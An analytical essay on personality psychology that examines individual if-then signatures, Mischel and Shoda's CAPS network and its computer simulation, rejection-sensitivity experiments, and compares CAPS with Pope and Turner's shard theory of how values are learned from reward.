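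Kuper, Breil and colleagues (2022), in *Individual differences in contingencies between situation characteristics and personality states*, estimated such slopes in five studies with 952 participants and 32,052 reports from everyday life. The slopes differed substantially between people, but their average reliability was only .47, meaning that a little over half of the variation in the estimated slopes was measurement error. The mean profile stability for verbal aggression at the camp was also .47, but that figure averages correlations between each person's two profiles, while this one measures how reliably the slopes distinguish people from one another.

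Kuper and colleagues also estimated that people's true slopes, free of measurement error, would correlate at .43 on average over a short interval. If we measured the same people twice with a reliability of .47 each time, we would expect their estimated slopes to correlate at only about .20 (.47 × .43). Weekly averages of behaviour correlate at about .9 in Fleeson's data, so they are much easier to measure.

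Participants supplied about 34 reports each, and the Spearman-Brown formula implies that a reliability of .80 would take roughly 150, about four and a half times as many. But the formula assumes that each person's slope stays the same while the reports accumulate. With a true stability of .43, the later reports might partly describe a pattern the person did not have at the start.

Two other results suggest that the slopes are more than noise. The slopes were only weakly related to people's average states and to their scores on trait questionnaires, so they are not just another measure of the Big Five. They were also related to one another in a pattern that four factors could describe. One factor concerned neurotic states, which suggests that people who become upset in one kind of situation often react strongly in others too. Part of an apparent individual signature may therefore be a broader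 sensitivity to situations.

### The same situation, or the same description of it

People's slopes might differ because they encounter different situations rather than because they respond differently to the same ones. If Nora's social occasions are parties and Tom's are budget meetings, the same sociality rating can cover very different events. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations*, published in 2026, addressed this problem with a laboratory study in which 186 students met strangers in weekly video calls, in groups of three or four. All groups followed the same six-week protocol, which began with friendly topics and later moved to moral controversies.

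The researchers compared models that used the same slope for everybody with models that used a separate slope for each person. Individual slopes fitted better for 28 of the 40 combinations of a Big Five state and a perceived quality. The other 12 involved threats, deception and romantic opportunities, which participants seldom perceived in these calls. In a second study, 1,596 people reported on their daily lives, and individual slopes fitted better for all 45 combinations. The laboratory result makes it hard to attribute the differences between people entirely to their jobs and friends, although no two live conversations are identical.

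A better fit shows that people differ, but not that we can measure any one person's slope accurately or that it will be the same next year. The second study also had too few reports per person, despite having 72,211 in total. The researchers tried to estimate how individuals responded to particular companions, places and activities, but many of these models failed because some participants rarely reported certain places or companions. A classic profile for each person, with one reliable score per kind of company, needs more than the 45 reports these participants gave on average.

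The study also casts some doubt on whether researchers can describe situations by their psychological meanings instead of by place and activity. A stronger sense that work needed doing went with more conscientious behaviour while people were working, but with less while they were relaxing. The relationship between perceptions and states differed significantly in 158 of 450 comparisons between kinds of company, place or activity. These are average effects across participants, not individual signatures, but they suggest that the "if" in an if-then pattern sometimes has to include both what is happening and what it means to the person. At the camp, "an adult warns the child" specified both to some extent, which may be one reason the patterns there were fairly easy to find.

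Self-reports are a more serious weakness of this research. A participant in a good mood may rate her situation as pleasant and herself as outgoing, although neither caused the other. Earlier research cited in the 2026 paper found that several links between perceived situations and personality states weakened or disappeared after researchers controlled for mood. *Individual Differences in Situational Contingencies as Personality Variables*, the DFG's description of a project that Niclas Kuper began in 2024, states that previous work relied almost exclusively on a single method, often self-report. Rauthmann and Sherman recommend adding ratings from bystanders and from people who were not there. This would make the research more like the camp study, where the observers' records did not depend on what a child thought had happened.

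Kuper, von Garrel and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Four Types of Person × Situation Interactions*, standardised the situations instead. In two online studies with 622 and 818 participants, they used 62 pictures and 62 videos filmed from a first-person perspective. People's responses to the same material differed greatly, even after accounting for each person's average response and the material's average effect. Watching a video of a party is different from going to one, but using the same material made it possible to compare people's responses to the same situation.

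Kuper and colleagues then tested whether participants' Big Five traits explained differences in how they responded to the qualities of a situation. Some combinations of a trait and a quality had a significant effect, but all were small or very small. Two equally extraverted people may respond quite differently to the same lively scene, and their trait scores explain little of the difference.

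## The CAPS network and its simulation

In 1995 Mischel and Shoda proposed that people respond differently to the same situation because each has a different network of thoughts and feelings. They called this network the cognitive-affective personality system, or CAPS. A situation activates some parts of it, which activate or suppress other parts and eventually produce behaviour.

The network has five kinds of unit. The examples in the table describe a man who is quick to feel rejected, at a party where his girlfriend is talking to somebody else.

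| Kind of unit | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Encodings | Categories for oneself, other people, events and situations | "She is ignoring me" |
| Expectancies and beliefs | What the social world is like, what an action will lead to, what one is able to do | "She will leave me in the end" |
| Affects | Feelings and emotions, including bodily reactions | Anxiety, anger |
| Goals and values | Outcomes and feelings to seek or avoid, long-term projects | Keeping her, not looking weak |
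| Competencies and self-regulatory plans | Things one can do, and strategies for managing one's actions and feelings | Starting a quarrel, going outside to calm down |

Mischel had published a similar list in 1973. The main addition in 1995 was affects, because research had since shown that feelings strongly influence thinking and can arise before people are aware of them.

### Stable links and changing activation

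In other theories of the time, people already differed in how readily certain thoughts came to mind. For example, one man often takes an ambiguous remark as an insult, while his colleague rarely does. Mischel and Shoda accepted this and added that people also differ in the links between their units. A link can be excitatory, so that one unit helps to activate another, or inhibitory, so that one unit suppresses another.

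They give the example of a woman who becomes irritated when she thinks people are ignoring her, and a man who likes to be left alone and becomes irritated when people tell him personal stories. She will be irritated and he will not in situations where people seldom start personal conversations, and the reverse will happen where people often start them.

Activation can also feed back on itself. Someone waiting for medical test results notices certain details and encodes the situation as a threat to her health. This makes her anxious, and the anxiety makes her look for more such details, which strengthens the sense of threat. The threat also activates a belief that she can do nothing about it, along with more anxiety and an expectation of bad news. Together these activate plans for defending herself. Much of this happens at the same time, so there is no single chain from cause to effect.

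The links between units stay much the same across situations, while the pattern of activation changes. A person can therefore behave differently at home and at work without any change in personality. If the same features of a situation activate the same units each time, the person will have an if-then signature. The repetition is never exact, because moods, memories and imagined events also activate units, and a man's thoughts differ from one day to the next even when he meets the same colleague in the same office.

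What a person attends to can change the outcome even when the situation stays the same. Four-year-olds waiting for a pretzel found it very hard to keep waiting if they thought about its crunchy, salty taste, but easy if they thought of pretzels as little logs. The network's links change more slowly, through learning, biological changes or psychotherapy. Mischel and Shoda warn that therapy may fail if it only removes the trigger or suppresses the behaviour, because a different trigger can still activate the same thoughts and feelings.

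The units and links are psychological, not anatomical. The thought "She is ignoring me" is one unit in the theory, but in the brain it might correspond to a pattern of activity across many cells that also take part in other thoughts.

### A partner who is tender and abusive

Mischel and Shoda apply the theory to people who are especially sensitive to rejection, many of whom grew up with violence or rejection at home. When such a man's partner pays attention to somebody else, he is likely to think she doesn't love him. That thought activates an expectation that she will abandon him, along with anger and anxiety, and these activate scripts for controlling her. He then blames her for what he does. The trigger can also be one of his own feelings. One man had sworn never to be a "wimp", which to him meant needing his wife, and he was most violent in arguments with her when he had feelings he considered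 wimpy.

The same kind of man may be unusually attentive and romantic when he has just met a woman who is not yet committed to him, or when his partner is about to leave. Mischel and Shoda reject the question of which man is the real one. They suggest that the tenderness and the coercion might be two scripts for the same goal, possibly to keep her.

This explanation is attractive but incomplete. The man is enraged on some occasions and tender on others when he sees signs that his partner may leave him, so some feature must distinguish the two kinds of occasion. Mischel and Shoda say that the situations have different "active ingredients", but they don't say what these are. Until somebody identifies them, we can explain his behaviour afterwards more easily than we can predict it.

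The man's behaviour also changes the situations he meets later. If he treats his partner badly because he fears rejection, she becomes more likely to reject him. He may have chosen her because she seemed to need him. If she appeases him when he is violent, and they are tender with each other after fights, the relationship may last long after it has become destructive. Children at a camp may also meet different situations. Others may constantly approach, tease, praise and warn one child, while another spends the summer almost alone. If these differences persist, and the children partly cause them, they are part of the children's personalities, but an experiment that puts everybody in the same situation can't detect them.

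### A simulation of a hundred people

To check that a network of this kind would produce stable patterns, Mischel and Shoda simulated a very simple version on a computer. Each situation had exactly two of six possible features, so there were 15 possible situations. The features activated four mediating units, which stood for unspecified thoughts and feelings. These units activated a fifth, which represented friendly behaviour.

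A simulated person consisted of 28 numbers, or weights: 24 for the links from features to mediating units and four for the links from mediating units to behaviour. The computer drew the weights at random from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of .5, and then kept them fixed. Person 1 had these weights:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From feature 1 | −.29 | .06 | −.56 | .24 |
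| From feature 2 | −.06 | −.62 | −.02 | −.14 |
| From feature 3 | .31 | −.38 | .20 | .21 |
| From feature 4 | −.05 | −.10 | .77 | 1.19 |
| From feature 5 | −.42 | 1.28 | .10 | −.15 |
| From feature 6 | .03 | .29 | −.12 | 1.06 |
| To friendly behaviour | .20 | −.56 | 1.07 | .55 |

Each mediating unit adds up the weights from the two features that are present. If the sum is positive, the unit switches on and passes its own weight to the behaviour unit. Otherwise it passes on nothing. Here is the calculation for two situations with no feature in common:

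| | Features 3 and 4 | Features 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | .31 − .05 = .26, on | −.42 + .03 = −.39, off |
| Unit 2 | −.38 − .10 = −.48, off | 1.28 + .29 = 1.57, on |
| Unit 3 | .20 + .77 = .97, on | .10 − .12 = −.02, off |
| Unit 4 | .21 + 1.19 = 1.40, on | −.15 + 1.06 = .91, on |
| Input to friendly behaviour | .20 + 1.07 + .55 = 1.82 | −.56 + .55 = −.01 |

Person 1 is therefore very friendly in the first situation and neither friendly nor unfriendly in the second, although the weights are the same in both. Each time, the computer also added a random number with a standard deviation of .3 to the input, to represent everything unpredictable about behaviour.

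Mischel and Shoda put 100 simulated people through the 15 situations twice and correlated each person's two profiles. These correlations, which measure profile stability, averaged .66 and were above .20 for 90 of the 100 people.

The size of this figure depends on how much noise the programmers chose to add, as Mischel and Shoda point out. Person 1's inputs have a variance of about .43 across the 15 situations, and the noise has a variance of .3², or .09. We should expect a profile stability of about

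.43 / (.43 + .09) = .83

which is exactly what the simulation gave for this person. With twice the standard deviation of noise, it would have been about .55. The .66 is therefore not a prediction that we can compare with the .47 for verbal aggression at the camp.

One of the illustrated profiles had a stability of only .13, although every simulated person had a fixed network. If someone's links to a behaviour are weak, or give similar results in most situations, noise will hide the pattern. An unstable profile therefore does not prove that the personality is unstable, and the Carleton students who showed no signature in conscientiousness may still have had stable networks.

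### Average differences without a trait unit

The simulated people also differed in how friendly they were on average, even though no unit represented a general tendency to be friendly. In Person 1, for example, unit 4 is on in 14 of the 15 situations and unit 3 is on in nine, and both promote friendliness. Person 1's average input is about .95, whereas the average across many people with random weights should be close to 0.

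Cervone, Shoda and Downey (2007) conclude in *Construing Persons in Context* that we may call someone conscientious because of their average behaviour, even if their mind contains no structure "of conscientiousness". The simulation supports this, but unit 4 in Person 1 comes close to being a structure of friendliness, since it pushes towards friendly behaviour in almost every situation. Nobody designed it to do this, so a network can acquire something that works much like a trait by accident, and presumably also through experience.

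Mischel and Shoda report that cross-situational consistency in the simulation was positive on average, without giving a figure. We can estimate it from the way they drew the weights. A weight has a variance of .5², or .25, and a unit has an even chance of being on in any one situation. With four units and the noise, the variance of friendliness between people in one situation is

4 × .25 × ½ + .09 = .59

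If two situations share no features, a given unit is on in both for a quarter of people. Their shared variance is then 4 × .25 × ¼, or .25, so friendliness in one should correlate about .42 (.25/.59) with friendliness in the other. If they share one feature, a unit is on in both for a third of people, and the correlation rises to about .56.

The simulated people should therefore keep their rank order from one situation to another better than real people usually do, largely because a unit that is off contributes nothing. If it pushed in the opposite direction instead, situations with no feature in common would not correlate at all. The simulation can show that a network allows some consistency, but it can't explain why the correlations in real studies were so often between .20 and .30.

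### What random weights establish

The weights were random, so the results do not depend on carefully chosen values. Most networks of this type will produce stable profiles, and they will also differ from one another in average behaviour. Mischel and Shoda found much the same with other numbers of units and other rules for activating them. This mattered because many psychologists took stable differences in average behaviour as a sign that people must have broad internal traits.

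But the simulation used random weights and no data about people, so it shows that a network of this kind could produce both patterns but doesn't show that anyone has one. A list with one fixed response for each of the 15 situations would produce them too. The network can also produce a pure trait. If all 24 weights from features to mediating units were positive, all four units would be on in every situation, and the person would be equally friendly everywhere apart from noise.

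The simulation also leaves out much of what is distinctive about the theory. Its four mediating units have no links to one another, so it cannot produce a feedback loop like the one between anxiety and threat in the medical example. The simulated people do not learn, and their behaviour does not affect the situations they meet next.

Later models filled some of these gaps. Cervone and colleagues describe how Gordon Bower rebuilt CAPS as a network that can learn from feedback over a series of social interactions. *The Virtual Personalities Neural Network Model* (Read, Brown and colleagues, 2018) describes a network whose central units are motives. Some are motives to approach things such as friendship or dominance, and others to avoid things such as physical harm or rejection. A motive's activation depends on a cue in the situation multiplied by the person's bodily condition, so the sight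 of food has little effect on someone who has just eaten. Acting on a motive then changes both the situation and the bodily condition.

The network's links can come from experience. Someone who has mostly enjoyed social occasions learns to associate them with reward, while someone else learns to associate them with rejection. Read and colleagues report that their model reproduces both the large variation in a single person's behaviour and, across many virtual people, differences that resemble the Big Five. The second result is less surprising because the virtual people differ from the outset in their general sensitivity to reward and to threat, which Read and colleagues connect with extraversion and neuroticism. The 1995 simulation had no such general differences built in.

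### Can the network fit any pattern?

If a network can produce a trait, a signature or almost anything in between, it is hard to see what behaviour would count against it. We can make this objection precise with the simulation. Suppose we replace the four mediating units with 15, one for each pair of features. We give each unit a weight of +1 from each of the two features in its pair and −2 from each of the other four. When both of its features are present, its sum is 2 and it switches on. When only one is present, the sum is −1, and when neither is, it is −4, so the unit stays off. Exactly one unit is then on in each situation, and we can set its link to behaviour to any value. This network can fit every possible profile perfectly, including a randomly generated one.

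The original version with four units is less flexible. Four units that are on or off have only 16 combinations, so a person's input can take at most 16 values, each a sum of the same four weights. Most profiles over 15 situations would not fit exactly. But the theory sets no limit on the number of units, and a real mind surely has more than four. Being able to draw a CAPS network that matches a child's profile is therefore no evidence for CAPS.

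The theory predicts that a person's profile will recur, whereas a random profile would not, and the camp study found that profiles of verbal aggression did recur. But a failure to recur would not refute the theory, because a defender could say that the child had learned something in the meantime or was thinking about other things the second time.

Some critics complain that the theory adds nothing new. The psychologist John Johnson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wrote in 1999 that CAPS merely gives new labels to desires, beliefs and abilities. *Does the CAPS Model Improve Our Understanding of Personality and Character?* (2016) argues similarly that the model restates common-sense platitudes in technical language and provides evidence for them. We do not need a theory of cognitive-affective units to expect a man to run from a rat if he is afraid of rats and believes that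 they carry diseases. The encyclopedia entry adds that CAPS does not specify whether such a cluster of fears and beliefs would be active in very many situations or only a few.

Andersen and colleagues, who use CAPS theory, write that it gives "relatively little guidance" on what the units contain. They draw the content from people's memories of parents, siblings and close friends, as in their experiments on strangers who resemble someone important to the participant.

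These are fair criticisms of CAPS as a general framework. Mischel and Shoda answer that researchers should apply it to one area of life at a time, such as how women respond to information about their risk of breast cancer. Researchers would first list the thoughts, feelings and goals likely to matter there, then find out how these are linked in particular people or types of people. If they measure the units before they observe the behaviour, they can no longer adjust the network to fit whatever happens.

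### Measuring rejection sensitivity in advance

Downey and Feldman (1996), in *Implications of Rejection Sensitivity for Intimate Relationships*, did this for people who anxiously expect rejection, readily perceive it and overreact to it. Their questionnaire describes 18 requests, such as asking a friend for a big favour or asking one's parents to come to an important occasion. For each request, students rate from 1 to 6 how anxious they would be about the answer and how likely the other person would be to accept. The score for the request is

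anxiety × (7 − expected acceptance)

Downey and Feldman measured both anxiety and expectation because they had found in interviews that the two did not reliably go together. The expectation rating is reversed before the two are multiplied, so a student who would be very anxious (6) about asking her parents, but is sure they will come (6), scores 6 × 1 = 6. Another who is just as anxious but thinks they will probably refuse (2) scores 6 × 5 = 30. The student's rejection sensitivity is the average over the 18 requests. Among 584 students the mean was 9.66, and scores were stable, with a correlation of .83 after two to three weeks and .78 after four months.

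In an experiment, 47 of these students each had a friendly ten-minute conversation with a stranger of the opposite sex, who was working for the researchers. The students expected a second conversation. The experimenter then told about half of them that the stranger did not want to continue, without saying why, and told the rest that there was not enough time.

Among students who heard that time had run out, feelings of rejection fell slightly, whatever their sensitivity. Among those who heard that the other person did not want to continue, the more sensitive students felt more rejected. Students one standard deviation above the mean in sensitivity differed from those one below it by about .4 on a scale from 0 to 3. Anxiety, anger and depression did not show this pattern. The experimenter, who did not know the students' sensitivity scores, noticed that the more sensitive students looked more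 upset or confused. One of them said afterwards, "I was worried that I had bored him", while a less sensitive student supposed that the other person had been in a hurry.

This is an if-then prediction that could have failed. Downey and Feldman had the questionnaire scores before any student heard either message, and the scores had to predict feelings of rejection after one message but not after the other. The evidence is modest, since each group had only about two dozen students and each student heard just one message. It shows that sensitive people as a group respond to a particular cue, but not that each of them would do so again.

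Two further studies looked at real relationships. One followed 73 students who began a romance after filling in the questionnaire. Those who anxiously expected rejection were more likely to see hurtful intent when a new partner behaved insensitively. Their partners' conduct could not have caused their scores, which predated the relationships. In the other study, rejection-sensitive people and their partners were less satisfied with their relationships. Jealousy in rejection-sensitive men, and hostility and lack of support in rejection-sensitive women, helped explain their partners' dissatisfaction. This fits the idea that people who fear rejection can bring it about.

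A trait theorist could also count these results as support. The rejection sensitivity questionnaire averages over parents, friends, teachers and partners, just as a trait questionnaire averages over situations, and it yields one stable score per person. Rejection sensitivity could therefore be called a trait, though a narrower one than neuroticism. CAPS adds the division into an expectation, a way of reading other people's behaviour and a reaction, so researchers know where to look for the trigger. But the content of these units came from earlier theories. In 1937 the psychoanalyst Karen Horney described people who feel rebuffed by a changed appointment, and John Bowlby's attachment theory traced such expectations to parents who did not reliably meet a child's needs.

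The four studies also leave half of Mischel and Shoda's example untested. They examine how sensitive people respond to rejection, but not whether the same people are unusually tender towards a partner they have not yet won or are about to lose.

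## CAPS and shard theory compared part by part

CAPS describes a network that already exists. Mischel and Shoda trace its links to learning and inherited temperament, but they give no rule for which experiences produce which links. Pope and Turner start with how values are learned. Their 2022 post on shard theory imagines a baby who does not yet value anything and describes how she comes to value juice.

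### From a reflex to a plan

The baby is born with a brain circuit that produces reward when she tastes sugar while hungry. One day she happens to grab a pouch of apple juice and sip from it. The reward strengthens the brain activity that led to the sip, which makes her more likely to do the same in a similar situation. After many sips she has a simple rule: IF juice pouch in view, THEN reach. This is only a reflex, and it doesn't help her when the pouch is behind her back.

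Her brain is also learning to predict what she will see and feel next, and so it builds a model of the world. Suppose the model includes some juice behind her, and she happens to turn round. She sees the pouch, the old rule makes her reach for it, and she drinks. The reward strengthens the turning as well as the reaching. After this happens a few times, believing that there is juice behind her is enough to make her turn.

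Once the baby can predict the effects of her own movements, she can choose between plans. By then, other rewards have given her other tendencies, such as moving towards a friendly adult, and she would reach neither the adult nor the juice if she kept turning back and forth between them. Pope and Turner describe the solution metaphorically as bidding, though no part of her brain has to know that it is competing. When the tendencies around juice are active, they make her more likely to adopt plans that she expects to end in juice, and perhaps less likely to adopt others.

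Pope and Turner present the details of this story as speculation, but it shows how much a shard can contain. The reaching, the turning and the planning all grew out of similar rewards, so each is a subshard of the juice shard. The context that activates a shard includes a person's thoughts as well as their surroundings. On the podcast AXRP (2023), Pope gave the example of a shard that activates when someone is thinking rudely and pushes their next thoughts towards politeness, so an observer could see neither the trigger nor the effect.

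Shard theory also makes two claims that do not follow from its definitions: shards are most strongly active in the situations where reward originally strengthened them, and people do not generally pursue reward itself. The baby, for example, plans to drink juice, although activity in her sugar circuit shaped her plans. Pope argued on AXRP that people would not want brain surgery that convinced them everything was going well in the world, however rewarding that belief might be.

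The first claim is hard to apply without knowing what counts as a similar situation. A child who has only ever drunk juice in her grandmother's kitchen might come to like juice anywhere, or sweet drinks, or her grandmother's kitchen. According to CHAI's summary, learning strengthens and generalises the thoughts that led to reward, but the juice story gives no rule for how far they generalise. A shard theorist who groups a child's past rewards is open to Allport's complaint against Hartshorne and May, that the researcher has decided for the child what belongs together.

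### The parts side by side

| | CAPS | Shard theory |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One thought, feeling, goal or plan | All the influences that grew out of similar rewards |
| Trigger | What a situation means to the person, including moods and imagined events | Resemblance to the contexts of past reward, including the person's own thoughts |
| Conflict | Units excite and inhibit one another | Shards bid for and against plans |
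| Origin | Social learning and temperament | Inborn reward circuits and reinforcement |
| Values | One of five kinds of unit | Every shard |
| Self-control | Strategies for managing one's own feelings and actions | Some shards steer the person away from contexts that activate others |
| What it explains | How people differ from one another in the same situations | How one mind comes to make the choices it makes |

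A shard is usually larger than a CAPS unit. To get the juice behind her, the baby needs a category (juice pouch), a belief (it is behind me), a goal (drinking it) and a skill (turning and reaching). CAPS treats these as four units in one network. In shard theory, the shard contains the pull towards juice and the habits that serve it, while the belief is part of a world model that all the shards share.

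This difference matters when a belief changes. If all of a person's shards draw on one model, a new fact should be available to all of them at once. In CAPS, a new belief affects only the units it is linked to, so a man may know that his girlfriend is loyal and still feel betrayed when she talks to somebody else. CAPS explains such cases more easily, because a shard theorist would have to say that his jealousy is triggered by what he sees, much like the baby's first reflex, and is unaffected by what he knows. The example also shows how important feelings are in CAPS, where they are separate units. They have no separate role in the juice story.

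The triggers are more alike, since both theories include inner events among them. Sadness or loneliness can activate a CAPS network just as a teasing remark can. In Mischel and Shoda's example, an adolescent in a cafeteria queue has milk spilled on him and takes it as teasing. In CAPS, his reaction depends on what a feature of the situation means to him, however it came to have that meaning. Shard theory makes a stronger claim than CAPS here because it also predicts in which situations his reaction should be strongest.

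Shard theory is vaguer about how conflicts end. Pope and Turner say only that the plan must "somehow" combine several conflicting shards. A reader of their post pointed out a parallel in the lamprey, a parasitic fish. Regions of its brain send competing signals for actions such as fleeing or tracking prey to a structure called the striatum, and only the action with the strongest signal goes ahead. Shards might work the same way, or their bids might add up, and the two rules can lead to different choices. Suppose a baby's juice shard bids 5 for crawling to the juice, while two other shards bid 4 and 3 for crawling to her father, who is holding a toy. She goes to the juice if the strongest single bid wins, but to her father, by 7 to 5, if bids add up.

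### Separate influences or a single whole

The two theories differ most over whether a personality has separable parts. Mischel and Shoda write that the system "functions literally as a whole", and they reject the view of it as a set of separate tendencies. For them, the personality is the organisation of the links. Shard theory starts from distinct influences, each with its own history, and explains behaviour by which of them are active and how strongly.

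Take the woman waiting for medical test results, whose sense of threat and anxiety feed each other. Let the situation alone raise her sense of threat by 1, and let each feeling pass on half its strength to the other:

threat = 1 + ½ × anxiety

anxiety = ½ × threat

Together these give a threat of about 1.33 and an anxiety of about .67. If a drug removes the anxiety, her sense of threat falls to 1, even though the drug does not act on it directly. The strength of each feeling depends on the other, so we cannot tell how threatened she feels by examining one unit alone. If the two were separate influences, the threat would have been 1 before the drug and stayed at 1 after it.

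According to Pope and Turner, shards range from simple reflexes to influences that can plan, but most are not subagents with their own world models and mental workspaces. They compare the typical shard to a thermostat or a bacterium in how far it pursues a goal. Pope also left open where one shard ends and another begins. When AXRP host Daniel Filan asked whether a single shard can both suggest plans and judge them, or whether different shards do the two jobs, Pope replied that there was no evidence for preferring either description.

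On this point, Mischel and Shoda's own computer simulation is closer to shard theory than to CAPS, because its mediating units had no links to one another. Each unit contributed the same amount to friendly behaviour regardless of the others, so we could just as well describe the simulation as four shards whose bids add up. It still produced stable if-then patterns and average differences between people, so neither finding is evidence that personality works as an interconnected whole.

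To test whether the parts form a connected whole, researchers would have to change one part and watch the others. Suppose a school abolishes marks, and the girl who copied on tests stops copying. If her fear of bad marks was a separate influence, she should behave the same as before around other people's purses. If the fear was tied to her view of herself as someone who has to get by on tricks, other behavior might change too. But even this result would not clearly decide between the theories, because in shard theory a thought can be part of the context that activates a shard, so one shard can activate another through the thoughts it produces. With enough such connections, a collection of shards would behave like a CAPS network, and the disagreement would be about how many strong connections there are.

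### Reward, other people and temperament

The theories also disagree about what people are born with. Mischel and Shoda include irritability, activity level and other aspects of temperament that are visible early in life. They expect genes to influence the shape of a person's if-then pattern as well as the average level of behaviour. Pope and Turner give the genome a smaller role. They argue that it can build a circuit that responds to sugar but not a liking for juice pouches, because genes could not specify where in the brain a child will later store the concept of a juice pouch. This argument is reasonable for juice pouches, but many broader preferences are partly heritable.

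Mischel and Shoda's theory grew out of research on social learning, which stresses how much people learn by watching and listening to others. In 2024, a critic who compared shard theory with research on learning and attention thought its neglect of social learning was a serious gap. The critic argued that people imitate from infancy and that most of the ideas behind their long-term plans come from what others tell or show them.

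Shard theory can answer part of this objection. A boy who has never burned himself may avoid a stove because his mother says it is hot. Her warning changes his model of the world, and his existing tendency to avoid pain then keeps him away from the stove. But on this account, what the boy avoids depends on what people have told him, so even a complete record of his rewards and punishments would not let us predict his choices.

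Pope's own evidence raises a related problem. He pointed out on AXRP that blind and sighted people have much the same moral values despite receiving very different information, and he concluded that morality is surprisingly easy to learn from varied data. In the same conversation, he attributed differences in people's values to differences in their experience. Both claims may be true, but shard theory then needs an account of which differences in experience matter. Without one, shard theorists can call learning robust to different experiences whenever people's values agree, and sensitive to them whenever they don't.

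The 2022 overview *Shard Theory* describes the research aim as explaining how a learner's reward schedule is related to the values it acquires. Most research on if-then signatures does not address this question about the individual. If all the children at the summer camp had shouted whenever someone teased them, each might have had a firm if-then rule that had long been rewarded, yet each would still have scored 0 for teasing. Conversely, a child might have a very stable profile because of an irritable temperament. The stable profiles of verbal aggression are therefore good evidence for the patterns CAPS is meant to explain, but only indirect evidence for shards, because nobody at the camp knew what rewards, if any, the children's earlier shouting had brought them.

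### Values, temptation and reflection

In shard theory, every contextual influence on decisions counts as a value, which has odd results. Doris (2002), in *Character and Consistency*, a chapter of *Lack of Character*, suggests a stricter standard. If a woman holds a value, we can expect her to mention something like it when asked to justify what she did. A dieter who eats a whole packet of biscuits may offer no justification and wish she hadn't eaten them. By Doris's standard, her pull towards biscuits is not a value, and in CAPS it could be a feeling or a habit. In shard theory, it is as much a value as her wish to be healthy. Pope and Turner may define the word as they like, but explaining how people acquire cravings does not yet explain how they come to hold principles.

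Shard theory offers an explanation for why the dieter might next put tempting food out of reach. On AXRP, Filan described people who do this with Oreos because they know they will want them. Pope replied that someone who assigned fixed values to eating Oreos and to being fit would have no reason to hide the Oreos, because they would weigh the two values and act accordingly. Hiding them makes sense if the shards active during calm reflection differ from those active when an Oreo is in view, because the first set can then keep the person out of situations that activate the second.

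This is a good argument against fixed, context-free preferences, but it does not favour shard theory over CAPS. Any theory in which temptation grows when the tempting thing is close would predict that people hide biscuits from themselves. In CAPS, too, people who know their own if-then patterns can control their behaviour by choosing their situations. Mischel and Shoda add other methods, such as deciding in advance how to respond to a particular cue.

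Filan also raised the harder case of his own veganism. He passes over the meat on a menu on principle, although he does not think it tastes bad. Pope tentatively suggested that people acquire a preference for symmetry in their beliefs, which leads some to extend their concern for humans to animals. That might be true, but a preference for symmetry is a very general influence that could be active in almost any context, and the juice story gives no reason to expect it.

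The critic of 2024 generalised from this kind of case, objecting that shard theory neglects top-down control. Attention researchers distinguish two processes. Something in the surroundings can capture a person's attention because it is loud or bright or has brought rewards before, or people can direct their attention according to their goals, for example when they make themselves follow a dull lecture. The critic accepted that shard theory describes the first process fairly well. In a 2016 experiment by Anderson and colleagues, colours that had earned participants money kept catching their attention, and the effect was stronger in people who released more dopamine. But conscious thought can also connect experiences from quite different contexts and combine them into one view of the world. For example, someone on a diet reaches for the juice, remembers the diet and takes water. Then she recalls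 hearing that diets are bad for mental health, and changes her mind again.

Pope's remarks on AXRP answer some of this. If thoughts can be contexts, a shard can respond to the thought of a diet. Pope also believes that the brain learns to reward or discourage its own thoughts. The critic conceded that conscious control is only an occasional interruption, and it does not always succeed.

Even so, the objection identifies a weakness in shard theory. The juice story explains in detail how a reward for sipping leads to reaching, and then to turning round, but it contains no comparable steps from particular rewards to a principle that governs what someone orders in every restaurant. Shard theory allows broad, reflective shards, but it has not shown how they would form or why they sometimes prevail over the shard that a biscuit on the table triggers. CAPS does little better, because it includes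 a category for self-regulatory plans but doesn't explain how people develop the ability to regulate themselves.

### Predictions and explanations after the fact

Shard theorists have used the theory to explain several well-known facts about behaviour, including the obedience in Milgram's experiments. On their account, school and work had rewarded the men for obeying people in authority, so the experimenter's orders activated a strong tendency to obey, while an unseen man behind a wall did little to activate the tendency not to hurt people. The explanation is plausible, but the theory gave no way to tell in advance which tendency would be stronger. If most of the men had refused, we could have said that friendship and family life had rewarded them for kindness.

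Shard theory does better with the differences between Milgram's conditions. People mostly learn kindness face to face, so a victim within reach should activate it more strongly than one in another room. Obedience fell when the men had to hold the learner's hand on the shock plate. The theory could have predicted the direction of this change, but Milgram had published the results decades earlier, and anyone who believes that suffering is harder to ignore up close could have made the same prediction.

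Shard theory's account of ordinary altruism rests on the same idea. Many people would ruin their clothes to save a child drowning in front of them, yet give nothing to save a child far away. If kindness grew out of rewarding contact with people who were close by and visible, it should be strongest towards such people. A rival explanation is that evolution gave everyone a bias towards those nearby. Only shard theory predicts that someone whose most rewarding childhood friendships were by letter or telephone would favour nearby strangers less than other people do.

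In the third example, someone who wants to eat less sugar avoids the sweets aisle. Shard theory explains this by saying that the shards favouring health lead the person to avoid a place where the sweets shard would be strongly active. As with the hidden Oreos, this is familiar behaviour that CAPS explains equally well. A riskier claim would be that people who always ate their sweets at home, in front of the television, find sweets easier to resist in the aisle than on the sofa.

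Pope and Turner knew that their theory might seem able to explain anything. To show that it cannot, they made up a false claim, that people surrounded by tall sunflowers become timid and easier to persuade. They looked for past rewards or punishments that could have produced this tendency and found none. On AXRP, Pope called the case "a retrodiction instead of a prediction" and said that most of the theory's successes concern facts about human behaviour that people already knew.

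The example shows that the theory rules something out only if we are strict about which past events count. Someone who believed the sunflower claim might have argued that children spend years among much taller adults and earn approval by giving way to them, so anything tall overhead makes people a little more compliant. This argument is weak, but it has the same form as the one about obedience in Milgram's laboratory. Pope and Turner could easily dismiss the sunflower claim because they already knew the answer.

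For a fairer test, researchers could collect recent, little-known findings about behaviour, reverse half of them, and ask people who know shard theory to pick out the true ones. The result would support the theory only if they did better than equally well-informed people relying on common sense.

A commenter defending shard theory under the original post suggested that the best way to refute it is to attack its assumptions. The theory would be undermined if the brain did not use reinforcement learning, or if evolution had equipped it with many specialised mechanisms for particular values. This is true, but confirming the assumptions would do little to confirm the theory. The brain could learn from reward and still acquire most of its values in another way, and CAPS is also compatible with reinforcement learning. When Filan asked for predictions that could fail, Pope said it was difficult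 to make them about people because their values are so varied. His clearest prediction was that an AI system that pursued the same goal in every context might be possible to build but would not be very useful.

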